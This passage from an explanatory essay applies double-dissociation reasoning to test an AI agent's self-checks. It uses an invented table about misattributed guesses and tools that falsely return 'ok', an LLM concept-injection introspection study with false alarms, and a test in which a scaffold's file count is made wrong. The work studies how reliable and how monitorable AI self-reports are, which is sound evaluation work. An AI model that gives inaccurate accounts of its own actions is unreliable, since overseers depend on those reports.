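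In an agent, the developer could damage two checks in turn. The scores in this invented example are the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points:

| Change to the agent | Recognising its own guesses | Noticing failed tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| Summaries lose their source labels | 30 | 78 |
| Tools return "ok" after failing | 79 | 25 |

Without source labels, the agent attributes its guess about the retry code to the user, but still reports that the security scan failed. When the tool hides its failure, the agent reports a clean scan but still attributes the guess to itself.

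The two scores can't both depend on a single quality, such as general carefulness, if more of that quality never lowers either score, as Schmidt and Biafora (2023) prove in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*. Between the last two rows, the score for guesses rises from 30 to 79, which would require more carefulness, but the score for failed tools falls from 78 to 25, which would require less.

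This argument requires knowing which direction on each measure counts as better. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* credits this point to Dunn and Kirsner, who noted that reversing one of the measures turns a dissociation into an association. The number of claims an agent withdraws would be a bad measure, because withdrawing more claims is an improvement only if they are false.

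Even a clear double dissociation is weak evidence about how the agent is built. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, researchers damaged a simple electrical system piece by piece and found that double dissociations need not reveal its components. In the invented example, the model might use a single process to compare its report with its context, and the two changes might remove different information from that context. The developer would still have learned that restoring the labels won't fix the tools, and that each check needs its own test.

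### Copying an effect or a mechanism

A check can have the same effect as a human ability without working the same way. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number exceeds a threshold. The rule could reliably detect such alterations without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

To tell such explanations apart, a tester needs a case where they predict different results. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt it was obsessed with a concept, but injected nothing. A model that monitors its internal states for tampering should not report an injection in these trials, while one that merely detects something unusual might. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections with few false alarms, often reported injections in these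 trials too. When the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injection.

The results show that success in the original test has a simpler explanation than introspection. They do not prove that these models lack introspection, and training might teach them the distinction. Lindsey also speculates that the simplest explanation of his own results is several narrow mechanisms, some of which may rely on non-introspective processes.

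For many checks the difference does not matter. If a user wants to know how many files the agent opened, the scaffold's count is better than the agent's memory. The difference matters when someone relies on the check outside the conditions of the test. A developer might see that the agent no longer makes false claims about files and start to trust its account of why it chose a particular fix. If the improvement came from the scaffold's count, it is no reason to trust that account.

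The developer can test this by making the count wrong. In some runs, the agent opens all 40 files and still has their contents in its context, but the scaffold gives it the line "Opened 31 of 40 files" before it writes its report. The agent should object if it compares the line with its context, but will report that it left nine files unopened if it only copies the line.
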